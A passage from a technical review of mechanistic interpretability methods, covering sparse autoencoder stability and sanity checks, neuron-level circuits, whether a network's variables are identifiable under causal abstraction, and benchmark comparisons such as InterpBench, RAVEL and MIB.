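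The unstable features are numerous but matter less than the stable ones. Because unstable features are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one, but removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. Unstable features were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

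The features that rarely reappeared between runs are not just noise, because together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The data determined the plane but not which directions in it to use, just as PCA could return any mixture of C and A. For such features, the subspace they span is a better candidate for an intervention than any single direction.

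Even after training on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 8% of features were still unstable. The older ReLU design had almost no unstable features, but it explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for the newer design).

A dictionary can be stable across training runs without being correct. In the XOR network, the seven-feature dictionary has the lowest possible penalty among those that rebuild every state exactly, so runs that reached the optimum would agree on it, even though its features don't include A XOR B.

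### High scores from random parts

Nobody knows the true variables of a large model, so researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations and how easy their features are to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested these scores on language models with randomised weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then measured how well the description picked out the words that activate it. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the trained and randomised versions scored about the same. The scores fell almost to chance, however, when every occurrence of a word received a new random embedding.

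An untrained network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, so a feature that detects one word is real and easy to describe, even though the network didn't learn it. Heap and colleagues distinguished trained from randomised models by counting how many distinct words activate each feature. In the trained model, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, whereas those from randomised models stayed tied to one or a few. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell sharply on a random GPT-2.

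Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They froze its encoder or its decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. On a layer of Gemma-2-2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability (fully trained SAEs scored 0.90), 0.69 for probing (0.72 when fully trained) and 0.73 for editing the model's answers (0.72 when fully trained).

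The limited-movement version's good scores don't show that learning was unnecessary, because its directions could still change substantially. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so 0.6 is a large similarity to gain through training.

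Korznikov and colleagues provide stronger evidence from artificial data, where the true directions are known. They packed 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and set each SAE to the correct number of features and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all directions were equally common. Recovery therefore depends heavily on the design, and an SAE can reconstruct the data well without finding the directions that generated it.

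### Features as probes

If SAE features are the model's own variables, they should make good inputs for a probe, especially when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and tested whether including SAE probes among the options improved test performance. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain with few examples, imbalanced classes or wrong labels.

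They also generalised worse to altered data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in French translations. It doesn't respond to the French phrase at all, so it is closer to a detector of the English words than of the concept.

Newer designs have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat earlier ones on the probing tasks of SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but beat them only marginally on the 113 datasets. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports a substantial gain on eight datasets with altered inputs, though probes on the raw activations still did better.

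*Position* (2025) argues that such comparisons test the wrong ability. A probe needs a concept that someone has already named, whereas SAEs are attractive because they might reveal concepts that nobody has named. Some of Kantamneni and colleagues' results support this. On a dataset of human and AI-written text, a feature that responds mostly to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82. This led them to notice that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another feature identified ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as grammatical.

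The researchers later found that an ordinary probe could also reveal both flaws. But they had first noticed the flaws through the SAE features, and knowing what to look for makes a second search much easier. An ordinary probe gives only one direction per label, whereas an SAE breaks the difference between two classes into parts that a researcher can inspect separately.

### Plain neurons

Unsupervised decomposition presupposes that a model's own neurons are too muddled to use. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption for the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest set of parts that preserves subject-verb agreement when everything else is held at its mean, and whose removal destroys it. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, which mixes all its neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before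 that mixing made the sets about 100 times smaller.

Arora and colleagues still needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features when they used integrated gradients to select them. They then switched to RelP, which computes gradients through a copy of the model that replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that matches it on the current input. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, on a par with SAE features. So part of the SAEs' apparent advantage came from how researchers had searched for neurons.

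The result is less surprising given the structure of an MLP. Each MLP in Llama expands a hidden state of 4,096 numbers into 14,336 neurons, applies a nonlinear function and maps the output back to 4,096 numbers. An SAE has roughly the same structure, but the MLP's neurons were trained to help the model predict text, and using them introduces no reconstruction error.

A small set of neurons can still be hard to interpret. The search returned 257 neurons for a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". A single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state on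 most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence that some neurons have a recognisable role, but not much evidence about the other 234.

### Task divisions that single units hide

In other cases, the variables do not correspond to individual neurons. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which task variables could still be decoded without the neurons that were individually selective for them. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) test this causally in 256-unit recurrent networks, each trained on 11 tasks. They ask whether damaging one part of the activity harms one task and spares another, while damaging a second part does the reverse. Each ablation targets one task. Accuracy lost on that task is the targeted loss, and accuracy lost on the other is the collateral loss. The score is the smaller of the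 two targeted losses minus the larger of the two collateral losses, or 0 if the result is negative. If the targeted losses are 60 and 50 percentage points and the collateral losses 10 and 5, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

The table gives the scores for two unrelated tasks. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports the stronger of two stimuli. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

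| What they ablated | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Someone who examined only the units of the tanh networks would conclude that the two tasks share everything. A more thorough search for groups of units raised the score only to 0.08. The contrast with softplus suggests that the activation function helps determine whether neurons are a good basis. This may be one reason neurons work well in Llama, whose MLPs use a function closer to softplus than to tanh.

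This method is supervised, because Saha and colleagues trained each subspace to contain enough information for its task. Such flexible training can produce spurious results, so their controls matter. On the motion-and-colour task, the learned linear maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Pairs of tasks that share a computation scored at most 0.06, as hoped.

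General linear maps, like the maps behind parasite features, can measure a signal along one direction and subtract it along another, so an ablation may disturb something other than the signal it measured. The controls don't rule this out. Rotations are less prone to this problem, so their 0.37 is better evidence than the general maps' 0.47. On the motion-and-colour task, rotations found almost no division, so the result there depends on the general maps. For image and language models, Saha and colleagues tested which items lie close together in each subspace but did no ablations.

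### When to search without a hypothesis

A researcher who already has a plausible variable in mind should test it directly rather than train an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on a high-end GPU to train one SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Training produces tens of thousands of candidate variables, and each would still need an intervention to show that the model uses it.

Searching is most justified when nobody knows what to test and a false lead does little harm. *Position* gives the example of auditing a model for biases that no one has thought of. If a feature suggests a bias, the auditor can change the relevant detail in the input and see whether the model's decision changes. A wrong guess wastes only an afternoon. It makes sense to start with the neurons, which require no extra training, and to try SAEs of several sizes and from several runs if the neurons are unhelpful.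 Training an SAE on a randomised copy of the model shows which kinds of feature would have appeared regardless of what the model learned.

The search is much less useful for showing that something is absent, because SAEs tend to miss rare properties. An auditor would want to find a bias that affects one decision in a hundred thousand, but the model may have such a bias even if no feature for it appears.

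## Whether a network has one correct set of variables

Sparse autoencoders of different sizes can split the same activations into different features. A better method might settle which features are right, but possibly no amount of evidence could. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. For a single network with fixed weights, the question is whether two conflicting accounts of its variables could both pass every test, even if researchers could record every activation and run every intervention. Whether retraining the network would produce a different solution, as it sometimes does in recurrent networks, is a separate question.

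### Counting the descriptions of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. The network is small enough to search exhaustively, and they searched it in two ways.

In one search, Méloux and colleagues started with circuits, which are subsets of a network's units and connections, and then looked for the algorithms they could implement. They ran every circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, so that the labels stayed consistent from layer to layer. They found 45,543 labellings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

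A unit can have several labels because its activations can take more than two values. For example, a unit that adds two bits outputs 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does. Both labels are acceptable if the later units can be labelled consistently with each.

The other search started with algorithms and looked for circuits that implement them. Of the 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR from AND, OR and negation, Méloux and colleagues tested two. They looked for alignments between each formula's variables and groups of units that had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159, including some for each formula.

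As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

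These counts exaggerate the disagreement. AND and OR conflict because the search allows only yes-or-no variables. The description "this unit holds the sum of two bits" covers both. The circuit test is also weak, because it ignores what the removed parts do. In the four-unit XOR network, 12 of the 16 subsets of hidden units pass the test, which are all the subsets that include h1 or h2. The smallest passing subsets are h1 alone and h2 alone, and each omits the other unit, which is its duplicate.

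*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that interventions on single components resolve the ambiguity in an equivalent case. Setting h1 to 1 when the answer should be 0 changes the network's output, but a circuit containing only h2 predicts no change. The smallest circuit that correctly predicts the effects of all such interventions contains both h1 and h2. Stronger tests can therefore eliminate many descriptions, but the 159 alignments had already passed a test based on interventions.

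### The any-algorithm theorem

An alignment map is the invertible function that turns activations into the coordinates in which researchers look for variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any invertible map is allowed. They proved that every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

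1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of all finite texts and of all digital images of a given size.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers satisfy this with probability 1, provided that activations are exact real numbers.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that would make the network give it. No input has to produce that state.
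4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

The XOR network illustrates the proof. Suppose the hypothesis is that its hidden layer holds A and a later step combines A with B. An unrestricted map can pass all the tests for this hypothesis, even though no set of directions can.

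We number the eight inputs from 1 to 8, in the order of the original table, and choose a map that sends the hidden state for input n to (n, n, n, n). Each coordinate now identifies the whole input, so the first can stand for A. Suppose the base is input 1 (A = B = C = 0) and the source is input 7 (A = B = 1, C = 0). Swapping the first coordinate gives (7, 1, 1, 1). No input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any hidden state that isn't already taken. With A from input 7 and B from input 1, the algorithm outputs 1, so we choose an unused state in which h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5. Doing the same for all 56 mixed combinations gives an IIA of 100%.

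The general proof repeats this layer by layer. Uncountably many hidden states produce each answer, and the swaps create only countably many combinations, so an unused state is always available. But in this construction the map contains the algorithm's answers and the network only has to be able to output them, so a perfect IIA is no evidence about how the network computes anything.

### Flexible maps in practice

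The theorem doesn't show that such a map can be learned from data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They used reversible neural networks as their flexible maps and trained them the same way DAS trains a rotation.

The first experiment used the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With rotations, IIA for the algorithm that compares each pair separately fell sharply in the third hidden layer, which would suggest that the two comparisons are no longer stored there. With flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, and it exceeded 80% even in the first layer of networks with random weights.

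An algorithm that carries forward the identity of the first object stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. A flexible map fit this algorithm with over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples but could not fit 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to represent the complicated function it needed.

They then used the name task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was which of two orders the names came in. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes, even though these models cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. Rotations had a nearly perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained.

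The result on random models fails two checks. The first is to run the model without a swap. Applying an invertible map and then undoing it changes nothing, so the random model still fails the task and does not match the algorithm. (Condition 5 is false here, so the theorem does not cover this result.) The second is to test with new names. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer align the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, flexible maps were still perfect and rotations still did reasonably well.

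### Generalisation as a constraint

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is useless. In their view, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed. If all maps are allowed, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task. They consider even this result informative, because the proof shows how to control the network through the algorithm's variables.

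Geiger and colleagues deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. Researchers see only a sample of that behaviour and want to predict what the network will do on other inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by judging sameness within each pair, the same method should work for arrows. A map that fits only shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore favour maps that find variables in a form native to the system, and they expect the right restriction on maps to differ between systems and tasks. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task.

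The experiment with new names supports this reply, since generalisation separated the trained model from the random one. But generalisation cannot always pick out one description. Consider this map for the XOR network:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4) \;\to\; (h_4,\; h_1 \oplus h_4,\; h_2 \oplus h_4,\; h_3) = (A, B, B, C),$$

where ⊕ means XOR. It is invertible on states made of zeros and ones, and we can let it leave all other states unchanged. If we swap the first coordinate and translate back, h1 and h2 become the source's A XOR the base's B. This is what an algorithm that stores A and B separately predicts, so IIA is 100% on all 64 pairs. The rule is short, works for every input, and produces only states that also occur naturally.

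Yet the network has no later step that combines A with B. The map undoes the XOR, and translating back applies it again. Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit with the same structure, which stores one intermediate result together with the final answer. They count it as an implementation of the two-step algorithm but recognise that many people would reject that explanation of the circuit's success.

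The two descriptions of the XOR network predict the same outputs but differ on what counts as changing one variable. In one description, flipping h4 alone changes a copy of A that the output doesn't use, while in the other it changes both A and B. The weights are a reason to prefer the description with A XOR B, because they connect only h1 and h2 to the output.

### The case for linear maps

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store variables in linear subspaces, meaning along one or more directions. It is attractive because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of activations, which lets it read such a variable in a single step. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear maps to find causally relevant variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and grammar. These studies show that linear variables are common, but they could not have found nonlinear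 ones because they used only linear maps.

Sutter and colleagues also lean towards the hypothesis, because rotations became more accurate as the model improved during training. They say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task. Linearity does not guarantee a genuine variable either, since linear maps can find the spurious links described in *Parasite Features*.

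Some well-known exceptions are mild. Language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they place numbers on a helix. Each of these variables needs more than a single direction but still lies in a subspace of a few dimensions, and a rotation can swap that whole subspace at once.

The concentric shells in a small recurrent network are an exception, because a vector's direction there gives the symbol and its length gives the position. Suppose that, in a plane, the base state is (3, 0) and the source state is (0, 1). Giving the base the source's position while keeping its symbol should produce (1, 0). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (0, 0), replacing the second gives (3, 1), and replacing both gives (0, 1). Swapping along any other direction also fails. Swapping the length works after converting to polar coordinates,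 which describe a point by its angle and its distance from the centre.

Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored nonlinearly in this causal sense in a pretrained large language model. Starting with linear maps therefore makes sense, but a failed linear search doesn't show that a variable is absent. A researcher with a specific reason to expect another format can choose a simple nonlinear map in advance. Training the same kind of map on a randomised copy of the network, and testing both maps on new inputs, would show how much of the success comes from the map itself.

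### Changing coordinates within a block

A method can find the right subspace without determining the directions inside it. For example, the sparse autoencoders trained on artificial data recovered a plane but not a fixed set of features within it. A group of coordinates is block-identifiable if the evidence determines the group as a whole but not its individual members.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, proved when this remaining freedom is harmless. They assume that the coordinates form a deterministic causal model, that researchers know how the coordinates divide into blocks, and that each high-level variable depends on exactly one block. They also assume that the high-level model is an exact causal abstraction, and they consider only interventions that set whole blocks.

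Under these assumptions, a change of coordinates preserves every possible abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it relabels the states of each block in any invertible way and then possibly rearranges the coordinates, with researchers keeping track of which ones belong to which variable. Two researchers can therefore describe the inside of a block differently and still agree about what an intervention on the whole block does.

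Mixing blocks breaks the guarantee. Let two bits x₁ and x₂ each be a block, and replace them with

$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2.$$

Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than setting y₁ to a fixed value, and recovering x₁ requires both y₁ and y₂. The earlier map from (A XOR B, A) to (B, A) mixes variables in the same way, so the two accounts of the XOR network differ on single-variable changes. A particular abstraction can still hold after some mixing, but some other abstraction will always fail.

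The theorem assumes the blocks are known, so it can't be used to identify the right ones. Zaghw and colleagues illustrated it with autoencoders trained on artificial data, each with two blocks of two coordinates. They edited a block in a reference autoencoder to set a chosen factor, translated the edit into the coordinates of other autoencoders, and compared the decoded results with the correct data. The normalised squared error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction without an edit. But only four of the ten other autoencoders reconstructed the data well enough to be included. The design also matched the way the data were generated, and fitting the high-level variables required labelled examples.

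### Living with several descriptions

Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique description may be unnecessary. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can likewise use any description that lets them do so.

Accepting more than one description of a network's variables is reasonable as long as the descriptions keep agreeing. If they predict different results for an experiment nobody has run, at least one of them is wrong, and the researcher should run the experiment.

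Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that varying the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters produced circuits with different parts but interchangeable functions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven defensible analysis choices and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

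### What a claim about "the" variable must specify

A claim that a layer holds a variable is incomplete unless it specifies the class of maps, the inputs, the interventions and the level of detail. For the XOR network, a complete claim would be that the hidden layer holds A XOR B as one yes-or-no value, as shown using rotations as the maps and swaps between all pairs of the eight inputs as the interventions. The table shows what else becomes acceptable if one of these is not specified.

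| Left open | Another description that then passes |
|---|---|
| Class of maps | The layer stores A and B separately |
| Inputs | The layer's variable is A, if every input tested has B = 0 |
| Interventions | The circuit is h1 alone, if the only test is to set the other units to 0 |
| Level of detail | The layer holds two copies of A XOR B, and either can make the output 1 |

The description in the last row is also correct, and it is the one to use for predicting what happens when only h1 changes.

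Specifying all four still may not determine the exact location. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can exist between the same network and the same algorithm. For example, interchange interventions on the XOR network's eight inputs can't distinguish the direction with equal weights on h1 and h2 from the one that also puts a little weight on h4, but examining the output weights can.

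## Comparisons on tasks with reference answers

Researchers need a reference answer to rank methods. They can build or train a network around a chosen mechanism, as with the composite digit network, and test whether each method recovers it. They can also take an ordinary trained network, agree on a hypothesis about its variables, and score each method by how often its interventions produce the output the hypothesis predicts.

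Networks designed to use known variables give the clearest comparison of methods, but the methods may rank differently on ordinary networks. Researchers can also test methods on real language models by using an agreed hypothesis about the model's variables as the reference answer. A low score is then ambiguous because either the method or the hypothesis may be wrong.

### Networks with a known mechanism

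*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights, so researchers know what each part of the network computes. Unlike trained networks, these compiled networks have mostly zero weights and activations and no features in superposition, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. The compiled networks also often have more layers than they need, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*.

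InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers trained by gradient descent to follow known circuits. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 name circuit. The training assigns each step of the program to an attention head or MLP, swaps that component's activation between two runs (an interchange intervention), and penalises the network if its output differs from the program's after the same swap.

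This penalty alone doesn't keep the computation inside the assigned parts. Suppose a network computes 3x + 2 by adding 2 to the sum of three units that hold 3x, x and −x. Swapping in the first unit's value from another input s gives 3s + 2, which matches the program. But swapping in the second unit's value from s gives 2x + s + 2, so the second unit can change the output even though it is outside the intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap parts outside the circuit and penalise any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right output on every validation example.

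Even so, setting some parts outside the circuit to zero changed the output, while mean ablation did not. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation is unreliable. A part that always outputs 5 would explain the pattern, because swaps and mean ablation leave the 5 in place, while zeroing removes a value that later layers rely on. Whether that part belongs to the circuit depends on whether a circuit should include constants.

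ACDC did best of the five circuit-finding methods compared. It uses exact patching to remove connections that barely affect the output. Attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, but plain attribution patching did poorly. The networks' gradients were very small, possibly because of the strict training, so this ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made.

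Researchers can't yet use these networks to rank methods for finding variables. Each network performs one small task, which leaves too few features for a meaningful test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the known circuit specifies whole heads and MLPs rather than directions inside them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that circuit benchmarks also don't test whether a method explains what the parts it locates do, and it builds a test of explanations from InterpBench.

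### Separating facts about the same city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) tests whether methods can change one attribute of a thing without changing the others. If a method has correctly found the feature where Llama 2 7B stores a city's continent, copying that feature's value from "Tokyo is a large city" into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer to "Asia". Copying it into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The score averages the success rates on these two kinds of test.

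| Method | Labels used in training | Score on new things (%) | Score on new prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole state | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Attributes, to select features | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | Attributes, to select features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | Attributes | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masked units | Answers that should change | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | Answers that should change | 56.5 | 57.3 |
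| Multi-task DAS | Answers that should change and answers that should not | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A swap that never affects the output would score at least 50%, because it passes on every pair for which the answer should stay the same. Principal components and SAE features therefore did worse than a swap with no effect, and distributed alignment search (DAS) did only about 7 points better. *PLOT* criticizes benchmarks for this reason when they mix these pairs with pairs for which the answer should change, and it reports the two kinds separately.

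Methods also ranked higher the more closely their training labels matched the score, and the top-ranked method trained on both halves of the score.

All five methods trained with labels, including a multi-task version of masking, did poorly on the same pairs of attributes, such as country and language, or latitude and longitude. Because the methods have different training objectives, these shared failures suggest that the model doesn't store the attributes separately.

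### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The widest comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), the source of the earlier example with 17 + 25. It has one track for finding variables and another for finding circuits. Both use four tasks:

- the name task, with sentences like the one about John and Mary;
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the question itself states;
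- multiple-choice science questions at school level, in an easy and a hard set.

The variable track adds the continent, country and language of cities from RAVEL. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The circuit track adds a small network with a known circuit for the name task, trained with InterpBench's method. Mueller and colleagues mostly left out models that can't do a given task, so GPT-2 small appears only on the name task. They fixed the source inputs for every base input in advance, and they keep a private test set so that nobody can tune a method to it.

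### Scores for finding variables

The hypothesised variables include the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question and the carry in addition, both familiar from the earlier examples. Each method picks features of a hidden state and is scored by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

DAS learns 16 directions for each of these two variables. The other methods learn a mask that selects which units, principal components or SAE features to swap. As a baseline, Mueller and colleagues copied the whole state. The table gives IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The position scores are for the colour questions.

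| Method | Position, Gemma-2 | Position, Llama-3.1 | Position, Qwen-2.5 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Masked units | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 60 (99) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Masked principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 54 (100) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Masked SAE features | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | not tested | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
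| Whole state | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the best average for position in all three models. It also leads on the easy science questions, though in Llama it beats masked principal components by only 74% to 72%. Mueller and colleagues find its success unsurprising because it is the only method that uses the hypothesis to learn features rather than just to select them. SAE features were generally no better than plain units. Principal components did particularly badly on the colour questions, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to having only about 100 training examples. The test set for that task has just 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

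All three masked methods beat DAS on the carry variable in Gemma-2, but Mueller and colleagues regard all the Gemma-2 results as being at chance. A swap with no effect would score about 25%. Half of the pairs are random, and it would pass about half of those. It would fail the other half of the pairs, where the answer should always change.

The 65% in Llama-3.1 is less promising than it looks, because DAS did well on pairs chosen to change the carry but failed completely on random ones. In one of the chosen pairs, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. Removing the carry from the base should change its answer from 92 to 82, which is also the source's answer, so a swap that copies the tens digit or the entire answer would pass too. Mueller and colleagues think the features hold the tens digit.

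They suggest that these models may have no carry variable or may store one nonlinearly, but the benchmark can't distinguish between these possibilities. A high score wouldn't prove that a model has a carry variable either, since the map in *Parasite Features* produced the predicted changes in Llama's tens digit by linking unrelated directions.

On the name task, four heads in GPT-2 small carry the position and the identity of the repeated name. The hypothesis predicts that reversing the position signal will change the logit difference by 4.01 and that reversing the identity signal will change it by 1.54. DAS had a mean squared error of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.22 and 2.35 for masked units. Even the lower identity error, 2.08, corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 1.44 logits, nearly as large as the predicted effect of 1.54, so none of these methods isolated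 the identity signal precisely.

### How much the DAS lead means

DAS is trained on the same kind of answers used to score it. The masks are too, but they can only select from existing directions. Testing on new inputs guards against memorised pairs, but DAS could still learn a link that generalises to those inputs even if the model does not normally use it. The rankings are therefore good evidence that DAS finds interventions that work, but weaker evidence that its directions are the ones the model uses.

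Averaging over layers adds to the problem. If a model computes the answer's position halfway through, a faithful method should fail in the earlier layers, which lowers its average. A method flexible enough to succeed in every layer scores higher. In Qwen-2.5, copying the whole state at the best layer was 99% accurate, about as good as DAS. DAS's large lead in that model comes from the other layers.

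A control task can show how much of a method's score comes from the method's own training. CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, subtracts each method's score on a version with arbitrary labels. DAS has larger raw effects there than copying the whole state, but after the subtraction it was no better at seven of nine model sizes, according to *Whose Effect Is It?*. MIB counts answers instead of measuring effects, so an oversized effect can help change an answer but adds nothing to the score once the answer has changed.

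*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) compares a new method with DAS on MIB's variables, using the same number of directions for both. It also includes random subspaces of the same size, a baseline that MIB lacks.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two later submissions to MIB from one team, both of which add nonlinear functions to DAS. For a city's country in Llama-3.1, they raised the average from 58% with DAS to 70%. The team submitted only one of them for the carry, where it scored 53%, compared with 54% for DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves, and ask for more controls.

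This warning is more serious when scores are averaged across layers. Sutter and colleagues found that the differences between layers seen with linear maps disappeared with nonlinear maps, which would count as an improvement under MIB's scoring.

Methods that don't learn from the hypothesis are also improving. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes features fitted to local regions of activation space without labels. These features, with a mask to select among them, beat the other unsupervised features on the colour questions and RAVEL, and were often competitive with supervised methods. The results are from MIB's validation data, not its private test set.

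### Scores for finding circuits

In the circuit track, each method ranks the connections between a model's heads and MLPs, or the parts themselves. Mueller and colleagues keep the highest-ranked connections, give the others their values from the source input, and measure the logit difference m. A circuit C has faithfulness

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every connection replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. They calculate f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and combine the results into the circuit-model distance,

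$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk,$$

where k is the share of connections kept. The best score is 0. Because they join the ten points with straight lines, a method that recovers nothing until it has every connection scores 0.75.

This measure is rather insensitive to how well a method finds small circuits. A method that recovers everything with 1% of the connections beats one that needs 10% by only about 0.07.

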